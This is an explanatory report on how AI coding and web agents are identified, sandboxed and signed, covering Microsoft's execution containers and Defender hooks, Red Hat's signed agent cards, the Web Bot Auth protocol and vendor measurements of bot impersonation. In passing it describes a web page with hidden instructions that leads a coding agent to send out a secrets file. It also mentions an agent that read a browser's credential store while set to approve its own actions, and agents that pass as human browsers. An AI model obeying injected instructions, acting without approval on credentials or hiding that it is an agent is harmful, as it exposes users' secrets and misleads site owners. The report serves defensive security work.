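The containers matured quickly. In June Microsoft warned developers that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat a container as a security boundary. It promised to fix the policies before a wider release. Agents also have to support the containers. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw supported them in October, while support in Claude Code was still to come.

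Companies that cannot wait for agents to have separate identities can use Defender, Microsoft's endpoint security software, to find agents by observing their activity. Defender covers more than 50 agents and tool servers, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). It records each agent's name, version, vendor, process, device and user account, along with any tool servers it can detect in the agent's configuration. The June version also showed whether an agent was set to approve its own actions. In the Sophos data, Claude Code was set this way when it read a browser's credential store.

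This inventory is better at showing where agents are than who is directing them. One of Microsoft's ready-made queries matches each agent to the users who have credentials on its device. On a shared computer, the query could return several people for an action that only one of them requested.

Defender can also inspect some agents while they work through hooks, which are points where an agent's program lets outside software examine what it is doing. According to Microsoft, Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before the agent makes it, and the tool's response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to send a file of secrets to an outside address, and Defender stops it before any data leaves. For supported agents without hooks, Defender inspects network traffic instead. An administrator can block such actions or only record them, and Microsoft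 recommends starting with recording.

When Defender raises an alert, it attaches the process tree and details of the agent's session. Huntress' analysts had to piece together similar information by hand from Codex's logs. Defender's checks look for malicious content and do not depend on the agent's signature, so they can apply to an agent whose program is genuine.

Execution containers also work on macOS and Linux, where they use existing tools for restricting programs, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap by default on Linux. Of the two versions, only the macOS one was experimental in June. Both limit what an agent can reach, but Microsoft listed session isolation, which gives the agent a separate identity, only for Windows. An administrator on macOS or Linux can still create an account for an agent by hand. This is a long-standing practice on Linux servers, where web servers and databases often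 run under their own accounts.

### One script in two logs

Suppose Dana, a developer, asks a coding agent on Windows to find the largest files in a project. The agent's model writes a short Python script, sizes.py. The agent saves the script, opens PowerShell (a Windows command shell), and uses it to run the script with the Python interpreter. The table shows a simplified version of what a detailed security log would record, first with the agent running under Dana's account and then under its own.

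| Step | Who signed the file | Log under Dana's account | Log under an agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | The agent's publisher | Dana: agent.exe | Agent: agent.exe |
| The agent saves the script | Nobody | Dana: agent.exe creates sizes.py | Agent: agent.exe creates sizes.py |
| The agent opens a shell | Microsoft | Dana: powershell.exe, started by agent.exe | Agent: powershell.exe, started by agent.exe |
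| The shell runs the script | Python Software Foundation (interpreter), nobody (script) | Dana: python.exe sizes.py, started by powershell.exe | Agent: python.exe sizes.py, started by powershell.exe |

All three programs have valid signatures. Only the script is unsigned. It determines what happens to Dana's files, and Python does not check scripts for signatures before running them. A defender could require signatures on all scripts, but the agent would then need a key to sign the scripts it writes, and a signature from that key would show only that the agent had written the script.

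The last log entry is recorded under Dana's account and looks much as it would if Dana had opened PowerShell and typed the command. An analyst has to follow the process tree back through powershell.exe to find agent.exe. This works here, but it can fail if the agent's work continues after the agent exits. If the script scheduled another program to run overnight, the Windows task scheduler would start that program, and agent.exe would not appear among its parent processes. The analyst would have to find the earlier log entry in which the script created the task.

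With an agent account, the scheduled program would normally run under that account, so its entry would still point to the agent. The analyst could also search for everything the account had done, and an administrator could disable the account without locking Dana out.

Neither log includes Dana's request or the model's reason for writing the script. If Dana had asked for something harmful, or if a file in the project had contained instructions that hijacked the agent, the entries could look the same. The agent account does not identify Dana either, so the company needs a separate record of who was using the agent at the time.

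Signing a program is therefore not enough to make its actions accountable. An agent account identifies which agent acted, and a record of its users can show whom it was acting for, but the instruction behind the action has to be found in the agent's own session logs or a similar record.

### What can change under a valid signature

Traditional programs mostly do what their publisher wrote, so the signature on a program covers most of what determines its behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends much more on material outside the signed file. The model often runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can replace it without changing the program on the user's computer. Instruction files may sit in the project folder, where anyone who can edit the project can change them. Users install add-on skills and connect tool servers after the publisher has signed the agent. Web pages, emails and command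 output also influence what the model does.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, makes the same criticism of BAID, an earlier scheme that cryptographically ties an agent's identity to its program code. When an agent acquires a new tool, its code stays the same, so BAID cannot detect the change.

Signing some of this outside material would help. A company could sign the instruction files it gives its developers, and its agents could refuse any altered version. But nobody can sign every web page an agent might read, and a signature would not make the text on a page safe to follow.

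### Signing an agent's description

Some agents introduce themselves to other agents with an agent card, a document that lists their skills and how to reach them. An attacker who replaced the card could redirect other agents' traffic or insert malicious tool definitions. *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how Red Hat, a Linux company, signs agent cards on Kubernetes, a system for running software across groups of servers. Red Hat could already verify the identity of a running agent, but that check would pass even if someone had changed the card before the agent presented it.

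Red Hat uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system that avoids long-lived keys. It works as follows:

1. An automated build process on GitHub proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, using a token from GitHub.
2. The authority issues a certificate that lasts for minutes and ties a signing key to that build process.
3. The build process signs the card and attaches its build history, which names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the process that produced the card.
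4. An append-only log records the signature, the certificate and the build history.
5. The build process discards the private key.

Red Hat's management software later checks the signature, confirms that it came from the expected repository and build process, and looks for the event in the log. The design therefore has the kind of log that ordinary code signing lacks, and it has no long-lived key for thieves to steal. An attacker who took over the build process could still get a genuine signature on a malicious card, much as Induc's code was signed after it infected programmers' tools.

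A more immediate weakness is that the current version accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even when administrators have chosen to block cards that fail the check. Red Hat allowed this so that teams could adopt signing gradually. An attacker could presumably avoid the check by replacing a signed card with an unsigned one, although an administrator might notice the missing signature.

Red Hat acknowledges that neither the card's signature nor the runtime identity check proves that an agent has the skills it claims. It is working on that problem separately and does not promise to include any of this in a supported product. A related experimental feature would refuse an identity to any agent whose packaged software is unsigned, to keep agents with altered software from joining the system.

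### Binding a certificate to an agent's tools

Zhou proposes certificates that stop working when an agent's tools change. The issuer makes a list with an entry for each tool, containing its name nᵢ, version vᵢ, code hash hᵢ and permissions Pᵢ. It then computes a single hash of the whole list and puts it in the agent's certificate:

H_cert = SHA-256({(nᵢ, vᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ)})

When the agent requests access at time t, the verifier computes H(t) in the same way from the tools the agent has then. It grants access only if H(t) = H_cert. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its hash changes, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new list of tools.

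The verifier makes the usual checks on the certificate chain and revocation, and also confirms that the agent's certificate permits access to something as sensitive as what the agent is requesting. Verification takes about 97 microseconds in the simpler of Zhou's two versions, so speed should not be an obstacle.

The certificate also names the agent's model, but a verifier usually cannot compute a hash of a model running on someone else's servers. Zhou suggests either hardware attestation or replaying recorded inputs to see whether the model gives nearly the same output. Replay depends on how consistently a model answers, which varied by a factor of 5.8 across the nine models from seven providers that Zhou compared, so replay would suit some models much better than others.

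The hash excludes conversations, memories and user preferences because they change with every interaction and would constantly invalidate the certificate. A hijacked agent therefore passes the check as long as it uses its approved tools. Zhou relies on signed records of interactions to help investigators trace such attacks afterwards.

Closed-source tools are another weak point. The issuer does not have their code to hash, so Zhou uses each tool's published name, version and interface description instead. The tool's maker, or an intruder in the maker's systems, could change the code without changing any of these. An ordinary update to an open-source tool changes the hash and requires a new approval. Developers who update their tools every week might soon approve the changes without reading them.

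The scheme probably works best for agents with a few narrow tools. A coding agent needs a tool that runs shell commands, and a certificate listing that tool would cover both Dana's sizes.py and a script that copied passwords. Limiting the files and network addresses such an agent can reach would restrict it more than an approved list of tools would.

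## Signing the requests agents send to websites

A defender can inspect the program, account and process tree of an agent running on a computer they manage, but a website owner has to work out who sent each request from the request itself. Since 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, has been developing a protocol called Web Bot Auth that lets operators sign their agents' requests. Each digital signature identifies the service that sent the request, and the website checks it against public keys in the operator's key directory, a file at a known web address. The protocol also covers search engines' crawlers and other automated clients.

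### Why browser names and network addresses fail

Websites have long recognised bots partly by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a browser or bot gives its name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the protocol, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that anyone can copy another client's text. Even an honest agent may have to identify itself as Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, if it works through that browser and needs pages to display properly.

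The network address that a request comes from is harder to fake, because the website sends its reply there. However, many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. The company and the agent's operator both publish lists of these addresses, but little ties the addresses to the operator, and other customers may share an address or receive it later. *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, a trade-press guide (Rijo, 2026), describes lists of approved addresses as out of date within a week. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

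An operator could also give each website a secret code that its agent includes in every request. This works for a few partners but not for an agent that may visit any website. Every website holding the code could leak it, and the operator would have to contact all of them to change it. With signatures, websites hold only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate the agent, and the operator doesn't need to contact a website before the agent's first visit.

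### One signed request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working document on 1 September 2026. That version still appears to be the latest, though the details may change before the draft becomes a standard.

Suppose an operator that owns the domain agent.example runs a shopping agent, and the agent wants a page from shop.example. The operator has already generated a pair of keys and put the public key in its key directory, at a path that the protocol reserves on every domain. The agent adds three header fields to its request:

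| Header field | What it contains | What the website uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The HTTPS address of agent.example | Finding the key directory |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts and four parameters | Finding out what the signature covers |
| Signature | The signature itself | Checking the request |

The four required parameters are:

- **created**, the time when the agent made the signature
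- **expires**, the time when the signature stops being valid
- **keyid**, a hash of the public key, which shows the website which key to use
- **tag**, which must be "web-bot-auth", so that the website can ignore signatures made for other purposes

The signed parts of a request are its covered components. They must include either the name of the website or the full address of the page, and they must also include the agent's entry in Signature-Agent. In simplified form, the agent builds a message

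M = (shop.example, agent.example, created, expires, keyid, tag)

and computes s = Sign(private key, M). It puts s in the Signature field and sends the request.

The website then checks the request, or a company such as Cloudflare does so on its behalf:

1. It reads the three fields and the tag.
2. It looks for a key matching keyid among the keys it has already stored for agent.example. If it has none, it fetches the key directory over HTTPS.
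3. It rebuilds M from the request it received and runs Verify(public key, M, s).
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if a check fails. It is unverified if the website cannot get enough information to check it, for example when the key directory is offline. They advise websites that are still adopting the protocol to treat an unverified request as one signal among others, since an honest operator's server can fail.

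Fetching the directory is itself risky because a stranger has chosen the address. An attacker could try to make the website send a request to a machine inside its own private network, or could supply an enormous file. Meunier and Major therefore recommend limits on the file's size, the time allowed for the fetch and the addresses a website will contact. They also forbid websites from following redirects automatically.

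The HTTPS connection shows that the keys came from agent.example, but nobody has to check who owns that domain. An attacker can therefore get a valid Web Bot Auth identity with only a domain name and a web server. A publisher applying for a code-signing certificate faces a much stricter test.

### Why a website must look up both the address and the key

The agent's identifier in this protocol is the address of its key directory, and the agent uses its current key to prove that the identifier belongs to it. An operator can therefore change keys without changing the identifier, by publishing the new key beside the old one and removing the old one later.

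For this to be safe, a website has to store each key together with the address where it found it. Suppose shop.example stored keys by keyid alone. An attacker could then do the following:

1. The attacker publishes a public key at attacker.example and sends shop.example an honest signed request. The website fetches the key and stores it.
2. The attacker signs another request with the same key but puts agent.example in the Signature-Agent field.
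3. The website recognises the keyid, finds that the signature is valid and records the request as coming from agent.example.

The attacker gains any special access that the shop gives agent.example, and can also get agent.example blocked by misbehaving in its name. The real operator cannot detect or stop this. Changing the keys in its directory has no effect because the shop never fetches that directory.

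If the website looks up the pair (agent.example, keyid) instead, it finds no match. It then fetches the directory at agent.example, which does not contain the attacker's key, so it must not attribute the request to agent.example. The antivirus products that Kim and colleagues fooled with pasted-on signatures made a similar mistake.

Jonathan Hoyland raised a related concern at a working-group meeting in Montréal in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Anyone can copy another operator's public key into their own directory. But the copier cannot sign anything with it, and the signature on the operator's genuine requests covers the operator's own address, so a website that looks up the key and address together should not be fooled. Meunier and Major also recommend that a directory server sign its response with every key it lists, to prove that it has the private keys. They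 do not require this when a website fetches the directory itself.

### Replaying a signed request

An attacker who captures a signed request may be able to send it again without having the private key. How much the attacker can do depends on what the signature covers:

| What the signature covers | What an attacker can send until it expires |
|---|---|
| The website's name | Any request to that website |
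| The name, the method (such as fetching or submitting) and the path | The same type of request to the same path, with different search terms or content |
| The full address and the method | The same type of request to the same address, with different content |
| The full address, the method and a hash of the content | The same request again |

A signature that covers only the website's name satisfies the draft. An attacker could capture this signature when an agent requests a product page and reuse it to submit an order form on the same site. The attacker would usually also need a customer's login session to place the order, but the shop's log would wrongly attribute the request to the agent.

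The signature won't work at other websites because it covers the name of the website it was made for. HTTPS should also stop anyone listening on the network from reading it. The most likely places to steal one are therefore probably the website's own systems, such as a proxy that decrypts traffic or a log that stores full headers.

Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. That is a long time for an attacker who can submit requests automatically. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. If the lifetime is very short, a small error in either computer's clock can make a valid signature fail.

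A website can detect repeats by asking for a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in the signature and uses only once. The website then has to record every nonce it accepts and share that record among all the servers handling its traffic, which may be hard for a large network. The draft leaves the decision to each website.

Operators have practical reasons to sign only part of each request. An agent that signs only the website's name can reuse one signature for many requests on the same connection, which saves computing time and data. Signing the full address can cause failures if a proxy reorders the search terms. Most automated requests have no content to sign, and hashing the content of the others would require agents to hold it in memory before sending it. Meunier and Major still tell operators not to use one signature for many requests. The signatures in several of their test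 examples are valid for 100 years, but they warn developers not to copy those settings.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

An address alone does not identify the operator. A website may know that agent.example belongs to a particular company, but it learned this from another source. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

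An agent may also do harm under its usual name. A hijacked shopping agent signs its harmful requests as usual, and they pass all the checks at shop.example. Requests that an attacker sends through a hosted agent they have signed up for pass too.

A signature does not show whether the user authorised a request, because it contains nothing about what the user asked for. If Dana asks the agent to compare prices and it buys something instead, the shop can still verify the purchase request. The protocol does not authenticate users, and its designers have left it to other standards to cover delegation, in which one party gives another permission to act for it.

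Adding more signatures does not solve this. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs its request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Websites learn even less from a request with no signature. Most requests have none, whether they come from people or software, so a missing signature does not show that the sender is human or hiding something.

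### Does identity help if it does not reveal intent?

In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (October 2026) objected that the web's new identity systems for agents can establish who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Alissa Cooper had made a similar objection at the Montréal meeting, where she asked whether websites cared about a bot's identity or were using it to guess at the bot's behaviour. She thought identity was a poor guide to behaviour. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, agrees that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a website decide whether to allow it. She adds that a website can sometimes establish that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission.

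The main reply is that a stable name is useful even if a website can't learn an agent's intent from it. A website that can recognise an agent on each visit can log what it does, limit how many requests it makes, and block it if it causes trouble. Website owners already try to do this by searching their logs for network addresses and User-Agent names, but signed names are much harder to forge.

This reply is convincing for operators that expect to return. A company whose agent shops at thousands of sites would lose business if those sites blocked it, so it has a reason to investigate complaints. The reply is much weaker against attackers, who can use a new domain for each attack or leave their requests unsigned. If an agent is hijacked, the name would not help the website recognise the first harmful request, but it would identify an operator to contact afterwards.

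Blocking by name is also crude when many people use the same agent. Websites see the service in the middle and not the user behind it, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Rijo (2026) writes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that by November 2026 websites could act against a single account behind a shared agent with a "Hashed User ID". This would let a shop stop one abusive customer without turning away everyone else who uses the agent.

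More precise identifiers make it easier to track people. Flanagan worries that websites could link a person's activities across services, and that an agent's requests may reveal more than ordinary browsing does. For example, they might show that someone needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. For much the same reason, Meunier and Major warn operators against tying a signing key to an individual. Designers of a signing scheme therefore have to choose between exposing users to tracking and leaving websites able to act only against the operator.

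People also disagree about whether websites should be able to identify bots so easily. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also feared that signing would give well-resourced companies easier access, while other bots and websites continued their existing struggle over access. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, saw advantages in identifying bots but accepted that a few established ones might accumulate most of the good reputation.

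Eric Rescorla has proposed an alternative in the IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026). The draft accepts that identifying each bot lets a website monitor it precisely and block it for misbehaviour, but warns that this could harm the open web. The working group gave each of the two proposals 40 minutes on the IETF's July 2026 agenda. An anonymous scheme would presumably protect Gillmor's price-checking bot better, but it would be less useful for finding the operator of a hijacked agent.

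### From a Cloudflare proposal to a working-group draft

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. Cloudflare's Thibault Meunier drafted a proposed version for bots. Cloudflare published the proposal on 15 May 2025, and Meunier (2025) announced it to the IETF's HTTP group the same day.

Companies began using the protocol long before the IETF adopted it. According to Rijo, Cloudflare first used signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025. On the same day it began testing a system that charges crawlers for access to pages, which requires identifying each crawler. On 28 August Cloudflare added a category called signed agents, for automation that end users direct. This separated, for example, an agent booking a trip for one person from a crawler collecting pages for its owner.

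The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that formed the working group on 23 October 2025, lists protection against impersonation and reputational damage among the reasons for the work. But when the group met in Montréal less than two weeks later, several participants asked it to define the problem before discussing solutions. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and one chair acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

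Brian Campbell suggested at the meeting that mutual TLS, in which the client also proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection, would take less work. But many websites receive their traffic through proxies run by companies like Cloudflare. The client's connection ends at the proxy, whereas a signature on the request itself can pass through to the website. The group adopted the signing draft, which Meunier and Google's Sandor Major were by then writing together, about ten months after forming.

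### Who signs and who checks

The main operators known to sign at least some requests are large technology companies:

| Operator | What it signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent's outgoing requests | In use |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | One key for the service, with separate keys for customers planned |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent | Experimental as of May 2026 |
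| Meta | Some requests from its Muse assistant and a search crawler | Apparently a test, seen since about 12 October 2026 |

AgentCore's customers currently share one signing key, so a website cannot tell from a signature which customer sent a request. Shared code-signing services have a similar problem. The planned separate keys would let websites tell customers apart.

Meta did not announce its test. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed the signatures. At the end of October, Meta's public instructions for recognising its crawlers still described only how to check network addresses, so a website that relied on them would not have known to look for the signatures.

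Card networks adopted the approach early because a shop needs to distinguish an agent making a purchase from a bot testing stolen card numbers. In October 2025 Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay, both of which use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. A shop still needs separate evidence that the cardholder approved the purchase, because the request signature does not show this.

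Cloudflare checks signatures across its network but requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified. This adds a gatekeeper that the protocol does not need. DataDome also checks Meta's signatures for its customers, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have released support for the protocol. Akamai, which also handles traffic for websites, promotes the protocol as a replacement for fixed lists of approved bots.

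Nobody appears to have published the share of agent traffic that is signed. The closest figure is a count of products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests, while seven published stable User-Agent names and network addresses. More companies have started signing since then, and the index did not measure how much traffic each agent produced. DataDome's Jérôme Segura reported only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, without giving a percentage, and said that websites still needed other detection methods. Google likewise advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default and to use its signatures as a supplement.

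Some agents may never sign their requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, notes that some agents work inside a person's own browser or app session and may look like an ordinary customer to a website. Signing would also be harder for these agents. A company that runs agents in the cloud can keep the private key on its own servers, but an agent on a customer's computer would need either a key that the customer could copy or a remote service to sign each request.

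## Evidence of impersonation and of agents that do not identify themselves

Because so few agents sign their requests, most websites must rely on the name a visitor gives. Attackers' bots claim to be well-known AI agents, and genuine agents look like people using ordinary browsers. Most of the measurements come from companies that sell bot detection or related security products. These companies see only the traffic that reaches their customers or their own sensors, they choose which cases to publish, and they gain business if the problem looks serious. One academic study and one researcher's decoy servers provide a partial check on the companies' findings.

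### Bots that pose as AI agents

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visitors were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, an attack known as credential stuffing. The visits stood out because a real shopping agent would do more than make failed attempts to log in. The figures come from Cequence, which sells bot management.

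The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted in five industries that week. The fake visits all came from one credential-stuffing attack on a single site, and such attacks produce enormous numbers of attempts. The ratio therefore shows how badly one attacker can distort an agent's apparent traffic, but not how many websites receive fake agents.

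Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes an actor that posed as 32 AI bots. Ahmed's (2026) *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* reports that the actor's scanner used names including those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, and looked for exposed credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files.

The best-documented measurement is GreyNoise's *threat actors posing as ai crawlers*. GreyNoise records scanning across the internet and sells the results. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, it saw six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity arrive from the same 824 network addresses, in almost equal volume. The requests also shared a fingerprint, a pattern that identifies the software sending them. GreyNoise then tested whether the crawlers were real in three ways:

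- It compared all 824 addresses with the lists that the four companies publish. None matched, although thousands of other sessions under the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's addresses.
- It looked at what the visitors requested. The six names never asked for robots.txt, the file in which a site sets out its rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other and never requested a credential file.
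- It checked whether the names were possible at all. Google-Extended is a word that site owners write in robots.txt to opt out of AI training, and no Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions under that name were forged.

Anyone can repeat the address check, because GreyNoise published the 824 addresses and linked to the companies' lists. The forged ClaudeBot name was identical to the real one, so a rule that checks only the name cannot distinguish forged requests from real ones. GreyNoise saw the requests but does not know whether any website disclosed a secret.

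In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes honeypots, decoy servers that offered fake Amazon cloud credentials and raised an alert when anyone used the credentials. Over six days, six rented Google Cloud machines tried lists of likely file names on these servers, including those where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their keys. Each run rotated through 43 to 473 forged names. The machines took more than 50 sets of credentials, and in two of the thefts they tried the credentials on Amazon's cheapest AI model about ten seconds later. The attempts failed because the decoy credentials had no permissions. hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person ran all six machines or several people shared a script.

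Reports from two other vendors give less detail. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than six million requests whose senders posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files. HUMAN Security's *Building AI Agent Trust* (2025) states that a "significant portion" of requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers came from other sources, but gives neither a percentage nor a method. The GreyNoise results make this claim plausible, but it adds little to them.

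Attackers impersonate AI crawlers and agents because websites treat them well. A site that wants to appear in AI search results may exempt AI crawlers from its bot defences. *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025), from the bot-protection vendor Radware, points out that interactive agents are an even better disguise, because they need permission to submit forms and complete transactions, whereas a crawler only needs to read.

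### Agents that look like people

Cequence's second case, by contrast, involves automated traffic that presented itself throughout as an ordinary desktop browser. This new traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's websites in September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed the carrier's multi-factor checks, reviewed bills, looked up trade-in offers and put phones in shopping carts.

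A browser update exposed the agents, because browsers report their version number to websites. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but in the unusual stream its share rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. Such a fast switch is typical of a company updating a fleet of cloud browsers, not of thousands of people updating separately. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

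The method needs a large stream of traffic and a well-timed update, so it cannot classify a single request as it arrives. It would also miss agents that run in their users' own browsers, because those browsers update when the users update them. An operator could avoid detection by staggering its updates.

The carrier's agent may have been Meta's Muse, though Pogorelec does not name it. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Muse also appears to websites as Chrome, and that its sessions rose more than thirtyfold in September. The figures come from Arkose Labs, another seller of bot and fraud detection, and cover its customers' logins, registrations, checkouts and similar transactions from July to September. Of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified identity. That share may have fallen a little since, because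 DataDome noticed signed Muse requests in October.

Arkose's data also show why websites cannot treat disguise as a sign of bad intent. An agent called Instinct uses techniques that Arkose associates with attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk, but Arkose linked none of its sessions or Muse's to an attack. Conventional bot detection also misses harmful traffic. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of them had bot scores too low to trigger conventional detection.

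Independent evidence supports the finding that many agents do not disclose that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documentation that 21 of its 30 agents do so by default. Six used Chrome-like names together with home or local network addresses, and one product, BrowserUse, advertised that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". The index relies largely on public documentation, so it records how companies describe their agents, not the traffic that websites receive.

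Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test websites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Between January and May 2026, they sent six AI web agents to the sites. An agent succeeded if it filled in a short form and returned a code that the page had generated for that visit. Some agents got past every defence.

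Fayolle and colleagues could still tell all six agents from human visitors, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser. Stealth features often made an agent easier to spot, presumably because disguising a browser tends to make these details inconsistent. However, their examples of human traffic came from their own machines. Visitors to a real website also use old phones, unusual browsers and privacy extensions, and the method would probably mistake some of them for agents.

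### What signatures would have stopped

Signatures would work well against impersonation. If the operator of the agent in the marketplace case had signed every request and said so publicly, the marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 visits without studying their behaviour, because any unsigned request under that name would have been a forgery. Google and Meta sign only some of their requests, so websites cannot be sure that an unsigned request under their names is forged.

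Signatures help only if the website checks them. Most of the forged crawlers were already easy to catch, since checking their addresses against the published lists would have exposed the fakes using all six names in GreyNoise's data. The attackers evidently expect many sites not to check, and they may be right. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten automated visitors in a test by DataDome, which sells bot protection. However, letting a bot read a public page is often harmless.

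Even where sites check AI names, scanners could switch to other names, although they would lose any privileges that came with an AI name. The fingerprint that GreyNoise tracked appeared with more than 1,500 names in 90 days, most of them names of ordinary browsers. hrbrmstr's visitors likewise used the names of both AI crawlers and outdated desktop and mobile browsers.

Signatures do not help recognise an agent that does not identify itself, such as the one at the telecom carrier. They also do not stop an attacker who signs honestly under a newly registered domain and discards it after use.

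### Why attackers have little reason to sign

Signatures make it easier to link one attack to another, so attackers will avoid signing unless something forces or rewards it, and little currently does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs, originally built for authorised security testing, that direct an AI model through an attack. The most prominent is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

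Someone who runs an open model on their own machines controls the software that sends each request, so nobody can make them add a signature. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) worry that attackers could one day run sophisticated operations this way, out of reach of any model provider or cloud company.

When access is resold, the provider's records may point to the wrong customer. hrbrmstr suggests that the thieves who tested credentials within seconds may have been preparing to sell them. An attacker who bought such a key would appear to the provider as the key's rightful owner.

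Axios reports that the hackers whose logs Cisco's Talos group recovered used mostly closed models, so open models only partly explain the lack of signed requests. A closed model does not lead to signed requests when an attacker uses a coding agent, because the provider's servers generate the commands but the attacker's own computer carries them out. The provider can notice the misuse and close the account, but it cannot sign traffic that never passes through its servers. It can sign only for agents it hosts, such as ChatGPT agent.

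The NCSC adds that these frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, though later ones may be stealthier. Defenders who can detect an attack from its behaviour do not need to rely on a missing signature.

### What a missing signature tells a defender

Suppose a website has already worked out that a visitor is an AI agent, and the visitor has not signed its request. How much more suspicious should the site be? The answer depends on three numbers:

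- p, the share of agent traffic that is malicious
- a, the share of benign agent traffic that is signed
- m, the share of malicious agent traffic that is signed

Unsigned malicious traffic makes up p(1 − m) of the total, and unsigned benign traffic makes up (1 − p)(1 − a). The chance that an unsigned visit is malicious is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

P(malicious given unsigned) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

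If 1% of 10,000 agent visits are malicious and attackers never sign, all 100 malicious visits are unsigned. The share of unsigned visits that are malicious then depends on how many of the 9,900 benign visits are also unsigned.

| Benign visits that are signed | Benign visits left unsigned | Chance that an unsigned visit is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 9,672 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 7,920 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 495 | 17% |
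| 99% | 99 | 50% |

The first row uses Arkose's figure for the share of legitimate sessions with a verified identity. At that rate, a site can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Even when 95% of benign traffic is signed, five out of six unsigned visits are benign.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share varies from page to page. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, which leaves 22.6% malicious or doubtful. If all of those were malicious, an unsigned visit today would have about a 23% chance of being malicious, hardly more than agent visits overall. That chance would reach 50% once 71% of benign traffic was signed. Signatures could therefore become informative much sooner at logins and checkouts than on pages that agents only read.

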